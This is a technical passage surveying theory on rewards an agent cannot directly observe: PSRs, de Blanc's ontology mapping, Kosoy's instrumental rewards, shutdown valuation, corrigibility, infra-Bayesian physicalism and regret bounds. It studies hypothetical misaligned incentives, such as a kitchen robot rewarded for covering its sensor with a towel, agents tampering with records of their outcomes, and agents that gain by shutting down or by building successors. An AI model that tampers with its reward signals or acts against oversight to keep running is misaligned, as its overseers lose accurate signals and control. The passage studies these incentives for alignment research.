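Baisero and Amato checked 63 POMDPs from the literature and found that 8 did not satisfy the condition. Six of the 8 were among the 60 POMDPs from a public repository kept by Anthony Cassandra, and the other two were among three well-known problems that Baisero and Amato added. These are small problems that researchers wrote by hand, often to illustrate a particular difficulty, so the results are weak evidence of how often a reward for a real system would fail the condition.

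One of the added problems, load/unload, shows how a failure arises. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, earning 1 for picking up an item at the left end and 1 for dropping it at the right end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The agent can be loaded or unloaded in each cell, which gives ten hidden states. The load never affects an observation, so the two states in each cell respond identically, and the rank is 5. At the left end, however, the reward is 1 in the unloaded state and 0 in the loaded state.

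When a PSR cannot represent a reward exactly, it can use the nearest reward it can represent. Baisero and Amato choose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over the hidden states. For the coin with rewards 0, 1 and 0.9, this gives about 0.13, 1.13 and 0.63, so the reward for C is again the average of the rewards for A and B. For load/unload, it gives 0.5 for every state at either end. The best policy under the original reward goes back and forth between the ends, while the best policy under the approximation goes to one end and stays there.

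*Value iteration*, which plans the best action for longer and longer horizons, converged in a reasonable time on six of the eight problems. The table gives the average return under the original reward, with standard deviations, over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Problem | Random actions | Best policy for the original reward | Best policy for the approximated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 1.4 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
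| line4-2goals | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.0 |
| load/unload | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 4.5 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| paint | −4.2 ± 1.4 | 3.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| parr | 4.3 ± 1.7 | 7.1 ± 0.0 | 6.5 ± 1.8 |
| stand-tiger | −122.3 ± 43.1 | 49.2 ± 23.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Baisero and Amato call the effect catastrophic. That description fits load/unload, where the approximation does worse than acting at random, and heaven/hell, where it earns nothing. It is too strong for parr, where the loss is small, and line4-2goals can't show any effect because all the policies score the same. A designer can't easily predict which case will apply. The approximated reward is a list of weights on test probabilities, and in load/unload those weights look harmless until the designer converts them back into rewards on states.

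### Adding rewards to the predictions

Earlier PSR methods either assumed that a suitable linear reward already existed or made the reward part of what the agent observes. The second approach changes the problem, because the agent can then use its rewards to work out the hidden state. In load/unload, for example, the agent could infer from a reward of 1 at the left end that it had arrived empty.

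Baisero and Amato propose a third way, the *reward-predictive state representation* (R-PSR). It replaces tests with *intents*, which are tests followed by one more action. An intent's value is the test's probability times the expected reward for then taking the last action. If the last action is a dummy action, which always earns 1 but which the agent can't take, the value equals the test's probability, so one set of formulas covers observations and rewards. The core set is again no larger than the number of hidden states. For the coin with rewards 0, 1 and 0.9, including the reward vector alongside the two outcome vectors raises the rank from 2 to 3. In all six problems, planning with an R-PSR gave the same returns as planning with the original POMDP, up to sampling noise.

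An R-PSR stores the expected reward alongside its predictions, but this doesn't make a non-instrumental reward instrumental, because an agent that sees only observations has no data from which to learn the expected reward. Someone has to supply the hidden-state rewards or show them to the agent during training. Baisero and Amato note that rewards are often available in training and missing later. Their model suits that situation, but it doesn't help an agent that must discover its reward by experiment.

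Much of the later theory avoids the difficulty by assumption. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2022) prove in *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for a PSR from a number of trials that grows polynomially with the PSR's rank and a few other quantities. They assume that the reward is a known, deterministic function of the current observation and action, so the agent can always tell what reward it has received. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) makes the same assumption. An earlier planning method, in *Efficient Planning under Partial Observability with Unnormalized Q Functions and Spectral Learning* (2019), builds the reward into the learned representation.

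Zhan and colleagues also give a reason to base the test on responses rather than on a particular set of hidden states. Some systems have a finite-rank PSR but no finite-state POMDP, and others need exponentially more hidden states than core tests. A designer can't list rewards state by state for such a system, but an affine function of its predictions is still well defined.

Research on learned representations keeps the two kinds of prediction apart as well. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, study encoders, which compress an agent's history into a short summary. They list predicting the next observation and predicting the expected reward as separate conditions, and a summary can meet the first without the second. They then show that the agent doesn't always need a separate reward model. If the summary $z$ is enough to predict the next summary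 $z'$, and the optimal action values $Q$ can be computed from it, then the expected reward is

$$Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big].$$

Here, the information about rewards comes from the action values, which the agent learns from rewards it receives in training.

### Carrying a reward into a new model

So far the model has stayed fixed, but an agent that learns may replace its model, and a reward defined on the old hidden states then no longer applies. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition no longer determines which states are good. The paper calls the agent's model of its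 environment an *ontology*.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the environment, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He instead looks for a map $\phi$ that sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. Each new state's reward is the average old reward under that distribution.

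De Blanc chooses the map together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise the total error of such predictions and of predictions of the sensor readings. The error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

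He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched the end cells and their neighbours with their counterparts in the old corridor, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The new reward is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as hoped.

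Kosoy doubts that such a translation yields an instrumental reward in general, because nothing in it enforces the dependences among the new states. The corridor can't show whether this doubt is correct, because every reward on it is an instrumental reward. Walking left and counting the steps to the wall separates all the cells except the first two, and walking right separates those, so the five cells are affinely independent.

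The translation is safe if each new state responds exactly like the lottery over old states that $\phi$ assigns to it. An instrumental reward on the old model then becomes the same instrumental reward function on the new one. But in that case the new model predicts nothing that a belief over the old states couldn't, so the agent had little reason to switch.

When the match is only approximate, the test can fail. Suppose the old model has two states that show a 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8 on every look, with rewards 0 and 1. The new model has three states. The first always shows 0, the second always shows 1, and the third shows a 1 with probability 0.8 on the first look and then repeats that reading forever. If $\phi$ only has to match the next reading as closely as possible, it sends the first new state to the first old state and the other two to the second, which gives rewards of 0, 1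 and 1. But the third new state responds like a lottery with an 80% chance of the second and a 20% chance of the first, so an instrumental reward would have to give it 0.8. This shows that choosing the closest match doesn't prevent the failure, though it isn't a counterexample to De Blanc's method, because his full criterion also compares transitions.

De Blanc presents his method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also covers only models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and motors, and the search can get stuck on a map that isn't the best.

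### Extending the reward once

Kosoy's alternative is to extend the reward to every instrumental state at the start, so each later model inherits it. The old reward must first pass the test. It then fixes an affine function on the mixtures of the old states, and the function's values on all other instrumental states still have to be chosen.

The old reward usually leaves the rewards of many observation sequences undetermined. Suppose the old model contains only A, which always shows 0 and has reward 0, and B, which always shows 1 and has reward 1. Two observations can give 00, 01, 10 or 11. The old reward fixes 00 at 0 and 11 at 1, but doesn't constrain 01 or 10. A new reward equal to the first observation, the second, or their average would agree with it.

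One of Kosoy's proposals is to choose the extension whose linear part has the smallest norm, so that the reward changes as gradually as possible from one environment to another. She warns that this extension is usually not unique, and the example of the two looks shows why. A natural distance between two environments is the largest difference in expected score that any experiment scored from 0 to 1 could produce between them. Under this distance, the norm of a reward on the four sequences is the gap between its highest and lowest values. The old reward already makes that gap 1, and it stays at 1 for any rewards between 0 and 1 on 01 and 10. Euclidean distance would pick 0.5 for both, but it depends on the coordinates used to describe the environments, and the problem doesn't determine which to use. Kosoy also considers projecting every environment onto the old model's mixtures, which requires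 a similar choice.

Her other proposal is to prefer simple extensions. By Theorem 1, every instrumental reward has an experiment and a scoring rule. If a computer program can carry out both, the length of the shortest such program measures how complicated the reward is. The agent could take the simplest extension, or average over all of them, giving simpler ones more weight. This gives a definite answer once someone chooses a programming language, but it assumes that suitable programs exist, and no algorithm can find the shortest one in general.

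Even with those problems solved, the simplest extension may not be what the designer wanted. Take the kitchen robot's old model, in which the sensor reads "clean" after a step of waiting with probability 0.82 if the floor was clean and 0.10 if it was dirty. The designer gives these two states rewards of 1 and 0. A very short experiment that fits is to wait, look once and rescale the result. If $q$ is the probability of reading "clean", the reward is

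$$\frac{q - 0.10}{0.72}.$$

Now the robot learns that a tea towel can cover its sensor, an event the old model left out. With the towel in place, $q$ is 1 and the reward is 1.25, more than for a clean floor. If the robot can pull the towel off, a slightly longer experiment that does this before looking would reward a clean floor whether or not the sensor was covered. After rescaling, this experiment would fit the old rewards as well as the original does, but a preference for short programs favours the original, which rewards the towel.

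## Rewards for past observations and for events after shutdown

A reward can fail to be instrumental because a sensor is covered. It can also fail when every sensor works and the agent always knows what its reward is, if the reward depends on a past event that doesn't affect what happens next.

### The win and lose rooms

An agent stands in a hall with two levers. Pulling a lever sends it to one of two rooms, which have signs reading "win" and "lose". The right lever leads to the win room with probability 0.7, and the left lever with probability 0.4. The agent reads the sign as it enters. Any action it takes there returns it to the hall, where the levers work as before. It receives a reward of 1 in the win room and 0 everywhere else.

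This reward is action-independent, and an ordinary reinforcement learner could easily learn from it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from the hall, always pulling the right lever has a value of about 3.3, compared with about 1.9 for always pulling the left one.

The reward is still not an instrumental reward function. Once the agent has read the sign, every action has the same effects in both rooms. The rooms are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same instrumental reward. If the hall has a reward of $x$ and both rooms have a reward of $y$, every policy earns $x, y, x, y, \ldots$, so no instrumental reward can give the agent a reason to prefer one lever.

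Giving the hall a reward equal to the chance of winning doesn't help. Under the experiment "pull the right lever and score 1 if the sign reads 'win'", the hall's reward is 0.7. But the agent receives this reward on every visit, even if it then pulls the left lever, because the reward measures what would happen if the agent ran the experiment.

### Semi-instrumental rewards

Kosoy defines a wider class of rewards that includes this one. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a *semi-instrumental reward function* $R(h,\mu)$ depends on the history $h$ as well as on the current instrumental state $\mu$. For each history, it must be continuous and affine in $\mu$. Theorem 1 then applies to each history separately, so every history $h$ has its own terminable policy $\pi_h$ and bounded scoring rule $r_h$, with

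$$R(h,\mu) = R_{\pi_h r_h}(\mu).$$

The agent uses its history to choose the experiment and the scoring rule, and the reward is again the expected score. For the win room, the experiment is to stop at once, and the score is 1 if the last sign read "win" and 0 otherwise.

Other rewards depend on both the history and a measurement. Suppose a resident tells the kitchen robot each morning whether she wants the room warm or cool, and never repeats it. The experiment is to read the thermometer, but the score for a warm reading depends on what she said. If the robot loses its memory at noon, it can still read the thermometer but no longer knows how to score the reading. Kosoy warns that an agent may never be able to estimate its reward again if it forgets its history. Her formal model doesn't include forgetting, since a policy always acts on the full history.

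The reward can depend on the history in any way. For example, a designer could reward the agent for having won exactly three times. The agent knows its own history, so the argument about lotteries doesn't restrict how the reward varies between histories. But the agent can be uncertain about the current state, so the reward for a mixture of states must still be the probability-weighted average of the rewards for those states.

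The test for instrumental rewards on hidden states is therefore easier to pass, because it now has to hold only for dependences among states that are all possible after the same history. The example with the win and lose rooms passes because the agent has read the sign, so the two rooms are never both possible. The load/unload problem also passes if the agent knows whether it started loaded, because it can then track its load from its visits to the two ends. A reward for the condition of the Flying Spaghetti Monster still fails, because no history reveals that condition.

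Any bounded reward that an agent can compute from its own history is semi-instrumental, including a penalty for the effort of its last action. The class is so wide that every policy is optimal for some reward in it, which is one reason Kosoy also studies the narrower class.

### Records in the world

Now suppose a board in the hall lights up when the agent returns and shows which room the agent came from. The win room and the lose room no longer respond identically, because they lead to different readings on the board. The experiment is to take one step and score 1 if the board reads "win". This gives 1 in the win room and 0 in the lose room. It also gives 0 in the hall, where the agent next sees a sign on a room. The original reward is now instrumental, although the designer hasn't changed it.

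Letting the agent look at the sign a second time would work too, even if it never took that second look.

The record doesn't have to be reliable. If the board is right 80% of the time, the agent can score $4/3$ for "win" and $-1/3$ for "lose", which gives an expected score of 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. If the board is right only 51% of the time, getting the same expected scores requires 25.5 and $-24.5$. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 25, although the reward itself is always 0 or 1. At 50%, no scoring rule works. Under Kosoy's definition, however, even a very weak record is enough, no matter how noisy the scores are.

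A record can make an action-dependent reward instrumental in the same way. Suppose the designer wants to reward the agent for pulling the left lever, whichever room it leads to. This reward is not instrumental if the levers spring back, because nothing shows which one the agent pulled. It is instrumental if the lever stays down until the agent returns to the hall and sees it. If the lever stays down but there is no board, the action-dependent reward is instrumental and the action-independent reward for winning is not. A log that showed the agent's last ten actions at a glance would make any reward based on those actions instrumental.

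Enlarging the state doesn't have this effect, because it changes only the designer's model and adds no lever or log to the world for the agent to read.

The agent may also be able to tamper with a record. Suppose it can change the board while in a room. Once it has set the board to "win", the lose room responds exactly as the win room does, so an instrumental reward has to be 1 in both. A semi-instrumental reward based on the sign would still be 0 in the lose room. The designer can distinguish the two rooms again by adding another record, such as camera footage, but only if the agent can't alter that too.

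Notes that the agent writes for itself are a poor substitute for the board. If the agent wins and writes nothing, the two rooms are again the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward could then depend only on whether the agent has a note that reads "win", which it can write even after a loss.

### The bodyguard robot

An agent can remember the sign in the win room, but it can never observe what happens after it shuts down. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only by blocking them with its body. This destroys the robot but gives the person a chance to escape, so it can be the best policy. Staying in operation helps with most goals, including guarding someone, but here the robot has to give it up to protect the person.

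Kosoy's formal model assumes that actions and observations go on forever, so it doesn't include shutdown. The simplest way to add shutdown is to use a special blank observation that the agent never receives before shutdown and always receives afterwards. Every state after shutdown then produces blanks forever, whatever the agent does, so these states are all one instrumental state with a single fixed reward $d$.

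Suppose the robot should get a reward of 1 for every step on which the person is alive, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Blocking the bullets saves the person with probability 0.9. The robot could also stand aside or pointlessly jump off the roof. The table gives the return for each action from the next step on.

| Option | Chance that the person lives | Return the designer intended | Return with an instrumental reward |
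|---|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the bullets | 0.9 | 9 | $10d$ |
| Jump off the roof | 0 | 0 | $10d$ |

"The person is alive" can be an instrumental reward while the robot is running, because the robot can check whether the person is alive. If the reward is for the person being alive after shutdown, no value of $d$ makes blocking the bullets better than jumping off the roof.

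The choice of $d$ also causes problems in ordinary situations. If rewards while running lie between 0 and 1, a robot can never gain by shutting down when $d = 0$ or by staying on when $d = 1$. With $d = 0.5$, it would shut itself down whenever it expected an average reward of less than 0.5 per step.

A semi-instrumental reward can do somewhat better, because the robot's history shows whether it stepped in front of the bullets or off the roof. The designer could set the reward after shutdown to 0.9 if it stepped in front of the bullets and 0 if it stepped off the roof. But the 0.9 is an estimate that someone made in advance, and it stays the same whether or not the person survives. This is the averaged reward again, and it has the same flaw, since a robot that knew its armour would stop the bullets would still get the reward for untested armour.

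### Ways to value what happens afterwards

Kosoy considers several ways to let the robot care about the outcome. One is to let it become a "ghost" after shutdown, which still observes the real world but can no longer affect anything. The states after shutdown then differ, because the ghost would see a living person in some and a dead one in others. An instrumental reward can differ between these states, so the robot has a reason to block the bullets.

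The robot only has to believe that it will become a ghost, and Kosoy suggests how this belief might arise. A *simplicity prior* gives more probability to environments that shorter programs can produce. For example, an AI might be connected to a camera that monitors a room. A program that simulates the room and outputs the camera's view would continue to do so after the AI shuts down, unless an extra instruction made it switch to blanks. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the prior makes the AI about 1,000 times as likely to become a ghost as to see blanks.

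Kosoy calls this construction very fragile and thinks it unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour. One reason to agree is that both programs predict the same observations until shutdown, so the AI never gets evidence against whichever one it started out believing. Its decisions about shutdown would therefore depend on details of how the designer measures program length. The imagined camera may also point at the wrong place. If the person escapes from the room, a camera watching the room would show neither a living person nor a dead one.

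A second option is to give up the guarantee that the agent can learn. Shutdown already undermines that guarantee because it is usually a *trap*, a mistake that the agent can never make up for. If a running robot can earn 1 per step, it loses $(1-d)/(1-\gamma)$ when it is accidentally shut down, which is $10(1-d)$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $1{,}000(1-d)$ at $\gamma = 0.999$. Kosoy's regret bound assumes that such losses stay bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent that has to learn by trying actions can't meet the bound if one of those actions may shut it down.

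The designer could instead require only *Bayes-optimality*, which means the agent does as well as possible on average under its initial beliefs. Rewards no longer have to be observable, so the model can include many shutdown states that all give blank observations but have different rewards. The bodyguard gets 1 per step in "shut down, person alive" and 0 in "shut down, person dead", and its returns match what the designer intended.

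Kosoy objects that Bayes-optimality is too weak because it guarantees nothing in any particular environment. A robot that wrongly believes its armour stops bullets will sacrifice itself for nothing and still count as optimal. She also considers Bayes-optimality too strong, because finding the optimal policy takes an infeasible amount of computation. She thinks weaker versions of both optimality and learnability might make the approach work, but she doesn't develop them in the 2019 essay.

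Kosoy's third suggestion keeps some learning by adding an advisor. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand a decision to the advisor and watch what the advisor does. This lets the agent avoid every trap the advisor knows about. According to Kosoy, the agent converges to the best policy given the advisor's beliefs, even though the advisor couldn't have produced that policy alone.

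To apply this to shutdown, she divides the hidden states into living and dead ones and makes these assumptions:

- No action affects what happens in a dead state, and the agent never leaves the dead states.
- Rewards in dead states can be anything, including rewards that no experiment could measure.
- Rewards in living states are instrumental, and the agent knows a safe way to estimate them, or can learn one from a set of candidates.

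The last assumption matters because an experiment can be a trap. For example, a bodyguard who shoots at the person's vest to find out whether it stops bullets could kill the person.

Kosoy thinks it plausible that these assumptions, or something like them, would allow a proof of learnability and a reasonable regret bound, but she leaves that proof to future work. Even if she is right, the robot's judgement about sacrifice could only be as good as the advisor's beliefs. If the advisor wrongly thinks that the armour works, neither of them will learn otherwise from experience after shutdown.

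The same reasoning applies to *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose that when the agent hands over control, the advisor tries to shut it down, and some reward function that the agent considers possible supports this. Kosoy concludes that the agent would then assist with its own shutdown. It also couldn't avoid the shutdown by building another agent to carry on in its place, because building one may be irreversible and so needs the advisor's approval. Both conclusions depend on the conjectured theory and on an advisor that wants the shutdown for good reasons.

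Kosoy also speculates that human self-sacrifice works this way, with society as the advisor. People would learn from others how to value states of the world in which they no longer exist. This could explain why individuals give up their lives for their families, but it would not extend to humanity as a whole, which would have no advisor to learn from. She finds this limit intuitive but offers no evidence for the model.

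### Valuing computations instead of observations

All these suggestions keep the sequence of actions and observations as the basic description of the world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later work by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, instead defines hypotheses that cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out.

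The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns how the agent handles uncertainty. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, she says the theory is for learners that can't assume their hypotheses include the real environment. Instead of the single probability distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent has, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. In the earlier example with hypotheses $T_+$ and $T_-$, always taking $a_+$ has a return of 9.5 under one and 0.5 under the other. Tossing a coin at every step to choose the action gives an expected return of 5 under both, so an infra-Bayesian agent whose set contains just these two would toss the coin.

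*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 essay for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, explains what such an agent values. The agent tries to minimise a loss that depends on which computations the universe *instantiates*, or carries out somewhere in some form. For example, the universe instantiates 7 × 9 if someone enters it into a working calculator or lays out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, because the state of the world is then compatible with only one answer. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, the world is compatible with several answers, and the universe has not instantiated the computation.

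In the bodyguard example, this removes the need for observations after shutdown. Let the computation be the person's next hour of thought, and suppose for simplicity that it has two possible results, $x$ and $y$. If the person lives, the set of results compatible with the world is either $\{x\}$ or $\{y\}$. If the person dies, nothing depends on the result, so the set is $\{x,y\}$. The designer can set the loss to 0 for a set with one result and 1 for the set with both. Blocking the bullets then has an expected loss of 0.1, and jumping off the roof has a loss of 1. The loss can still depend on what happens after the robot is destroyed, because the robot's body is just another part of the universe.

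The win room no longer needs a board either. When the agent reads the sign, the universe runs the agent's program with "win" as its latest input, and this computation remains part of the universe's history after every trace of it is gone.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* claims that this approach automatically solves the problem of unobserved rewards. The approach does solve the problem of defining such rewards. It also gives all physicalist agents the same domain for their rewards, so a robot with a camera and a robot with a microphone can have the same goal. But the designer has to express every goal in terms of computations, which is natural for goals about people's thoughts and experiences but less so for goals about paperclips, like Clippy's.

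The original version also had a serious restriction called the *monotonicity principle*. If a hypothesis allowed a set of compatible results, it also had to allow every smaller set within it that contained the correct result. Every hypothesis therefore allowed for the possibility that the universe runs every computation. Combined with the worst-case rule, this strangely limits what the agent can want. Suppose one agent wants a person's thoughts to continue and another wants a person's pain to stop. Each has a loss of 0 if it gets what it wants and 1 if it doesn't. The table shows their worst-case losses.

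| Goal | The computation runs | It doesn't run, original version | It doesn't run, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the thoughts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop the pain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original version, an agent that stops the pain must still consider that the pain may continue somewhere, so stopping it doesn't reduce the worst-case loss. A bodyguard could sacrifice itself to save a life, but it would have no reason to sacrifice itself to prevent torture.

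The 2025 version removes the restriction with a *conservative bridge transform*. It starts only from the largest sets of compatible results, so a hypothesis can now imply that certain computations aren't running. The drawback is that narrowing the agent's beliefs can add a possibility, which never happens with the original transform. The essay gives an example with two possible results and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about how the results and the state are connected confidently concludes that there is no connection, and that both results are compatible with the world. If it then becomes certain of one result, the transform gives a set with only that result, which the agent had previously ruled out.

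Neither version yet replaces what Kosoy proved in 2019. According to the 2025 essay, the theory's biggest gap is its lack of a connection to learning theory. The framework still needs a definition of regret under which a physicalist agent can learn, and proofs that this regret stays small. According to the essay, these guarantees will require some assumptions about the agent, such as an uncorrupted memory. A physicalist bodyguard can prefer the outcome in which the person lives, but no one has yet proved that it could learn which of its actions lead to that outcome.

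## Learning a reward that must be measured by experiment

Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent that keeps running can learn, as long as it can measure its reward and no mistake is permanent. Her example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is a robot that sorts solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot can see every ball and bin and can tell the two metals apart, but it has to run an experiment on a ball to find out which metal is heavier.

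The robot therefore knows the full state of the world without knowing what that state is worth. "Silver ball in the heavy bin" is only a label until the robot learns how silver and gold behave when it weighs them. Formally, the robot has a set $\mathcal H$ of hypotheses about the transition probabilities. Each hypothesis $T$ turns a state $s$ into an instrumental state $I_T(s)$, and so gives it a reward:

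$$R_T(s) = R\big(s, I_T(s)\big).$$

The robot knows the function $R$ from the start. It doesn't know $T$.

### Alternating between acting and measuring

Kosoy adapts *posterior sampling*, a standard method in which an agent acts on a randomly chosen hypothesis. Her version repeats three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, giving each one its current probability.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps, from 1 to $2L-1$, so that an episode lasts $L$ steps on average.
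3. Run the experiment that measures the reward of the state in which the episode ended.

The robot updates its probabilities on everything it observes. Suppose it begins with even odds on gold and silver, and a weighing gives the right answer 80% of the time. After one weighing, it acts on the favoured hypothesis with probability 0.8, so it sorts correctly with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Always acting on the favoured hypothesis would raise this to 0.8. In ordinary reinforcement learning, drawing a hypothesis at random is useful because acting on a doubtful hypothesis tests it. But putting silver in the heavy bin doesn't test whether silver is heavy, so the robot also needs the experiment.

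The random episode length lets the robot measure wherever it spends time. If the robot alternated between two states and every episode had the same even length, every episode would end in the state where it began, and the robot might never measure the other one. With random lengths, each step the robot reaches in an episode has at least a $1/(2L)$ chance of being the last, and the proof relies on this.

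The designer still has to choose $L$. Suppose the robot has 10,000 steps, sorts one ball per step, and earns 1 for each correct ball. A weighing always gives the right answer but takes five steps, during which the robot earns nothing. Before the first weighing, the robot guesses, so on average it earns half the reward it could.

| Average episode length | Lost before the first weighing | Lost while weighing | Total lost |
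|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| 315 | 158 | 156 | 314 |
| 1,995 | 998 | 25 | 1,023 |

A robot that weighed one ball at the start and no others would lose only 5. Kosoy's algorithm is wasteful here because it keeps measuring at the same rate forever. It makes more sense when measurements are noisy and many states need separate measurements, the case her theorem is designed for.

### The regret bound

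Theorem 2 concerns the limit in which the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future. It states that there is a constant $C$, the same for every problem, such that a suitable choice of $L$ for each $\gamma$ gives

$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{\mathcal R(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{K\,(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \le C,$$

$$K = (\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}}+1)(D_{\text{RVO}}+1).$$

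For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret is therefore at most about $C$ times the cube root. The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal R(\gamma)$ is the regret, averaged over the agent's initial beliefs. Kosoy multiplies returns by $1-\gamma$, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the regret also lies between 0 and 1.
- $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest average time the experiment can take, over all states and environments.
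- $\tau$ is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, under any hypothesis, as $\gamma$ approaches 1.
- $D_{\text{MB}}$ measures how many different reward functions the hypotheses allow. It is 0 for a finite number, and 1 for a typical family with one continuous parameter.
- $D_{\text{RVO}}$ is, roughly, the length of the longest list of states in which each reward could still surprise an agent that had already measured the ones before it.

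If the robot knows everything except which metal is heavier, only two reward functions are possible. Then $D_{\text{MB}} = 0$ and $D_{\text{RVO}} = 1$, because one accurate measurement determines all the other rewards.

The no-traps assumption is that $\tau$ is finite. It fails if the robot can break its only arm while sorting or weighing a ball, and the theorem's guarantee then does not apply.

The time $t_{\text{est}}$ must also be finite, because an experiment that is certain to stop can still take infinitely long on average. Kosoy proves that a short enough experiment exists if the influence of later observations on the reward shrinks geometrically, as in the earlier reward, which gives the $k$-th look a weight of $2^{-k}$.

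The cube root in her result comes from balancing two losses. Roughly $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ future steps count toward the agent's return, and in that time it makes about $n/L$ measurements. Errors in an average of noisy measurements shrink with the square root of their number, so the agent loses about $\sqrt{L/n}$ per step by acting on a mistaken reward. It also loses about $(\tau + t_{\text{est}})/L$ per step to interruptions, because each one takes time and may leave it in a bad state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two losses balance when the episode length $L$ grows as $n^{1/3}$, and both then shrink as $n^{-1/3}$. If $n$ is 1,000 times as large, episodes should be 10 times as long, and the agent loses a tenth as much per step.

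With $\tau = 15$ and $t_{\text{est}} = 5$, the cube root for the ball-sorting robot is 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.999$, 0.08 at $\gamma = 0.999999$, and 0.009 at $1-\gamma = 10^{-9}$. The regret can't exceed 1, so even if $C$ is as small as 1, the bound becomes informative only for very patient agents.

### Why the transition rules drop out

The bound depends on how many reward functions are possible but not on how many transition rules are, even though the agent has to learn both. This is because the agent sees a transition on every step but measures a reward only about once every $L$ steps. The proof therefore has one term for learning the rewards, which is about the cube root of $(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, and another for learning the transition rules, which is about the square root of the same quantity. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first,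 so it does not appear in the theorem.

This happens slowly. At $\gamma = 0.999999$, the square root is still about a sixth of the cube root, and it has a much larger coefficient. In the proof, that coefficient includes the factor $|S|\sqrt{|S||A|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. This factor is 2,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. Kosoy warns that the missing term might matter in practice, because realistic models can have exponentially many states.

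The theorem also requires the agent to observe the full state. It covers the ball-sorting robot but not Clippy's closed box, where the shape of the metal is hidden, although the box best illustrates why an agent would need the bound. Kosoy left hidden states to later work.

### Paying to see the reward

In a 2016 workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues studied the simpler version of the problem, in which each observation of the reward has a fixed query cost $c$. They began with a *bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with fixed but unknown average rewards.

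The penalty for observing a reward matters most when two options are nearly equal. If their average rewards differ by 0.01, the agent needs about 10,000 trials to tell which is better. In an ordinary bandit, trying the worse option that often loses only 100 in total reward. If each observation carries a penalty of 2, the same information reduces the total by 20,000, and the agent can make up that loss only if it has more than two million steps left.

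Krueger and colleagues conclude from existing theory that the worst-case regret over $n$ steps grows as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ for an ordinary bandit. For a million steps, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Kosoy's bound has the same exponent, since a loss per step of $n^{-1/3}$ adds up to $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ steps, up to logarithms. Queries that carry a penalty are a special case of her setting, so the agreement suggests that the cube root comes from the penalty for measuring, and that a better algorithm couldn't remove it in general.

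Taking an action and measuring the reward always yields less immediate reward than taking the same action without measuring. Many learning methods therefore never measure. An *optimistic* agent, which assumes the best about whatever it doesn't know, takes the action it hopes is best. An agent that acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis has no reason to measure, because the hypothesis already specifies the reward. This is why Kosoy has to schedule the experiments separately.

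For bandits, Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to query for some time and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth its cost now, it will be worth even less later, because the agent will have the same information and fewer steps in which to use the answer. Their stopping rule estimates how many queries it would take to change which option the agent rates best. The agent keeps querying as long as those queries would cost less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 steps and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across the two costs.

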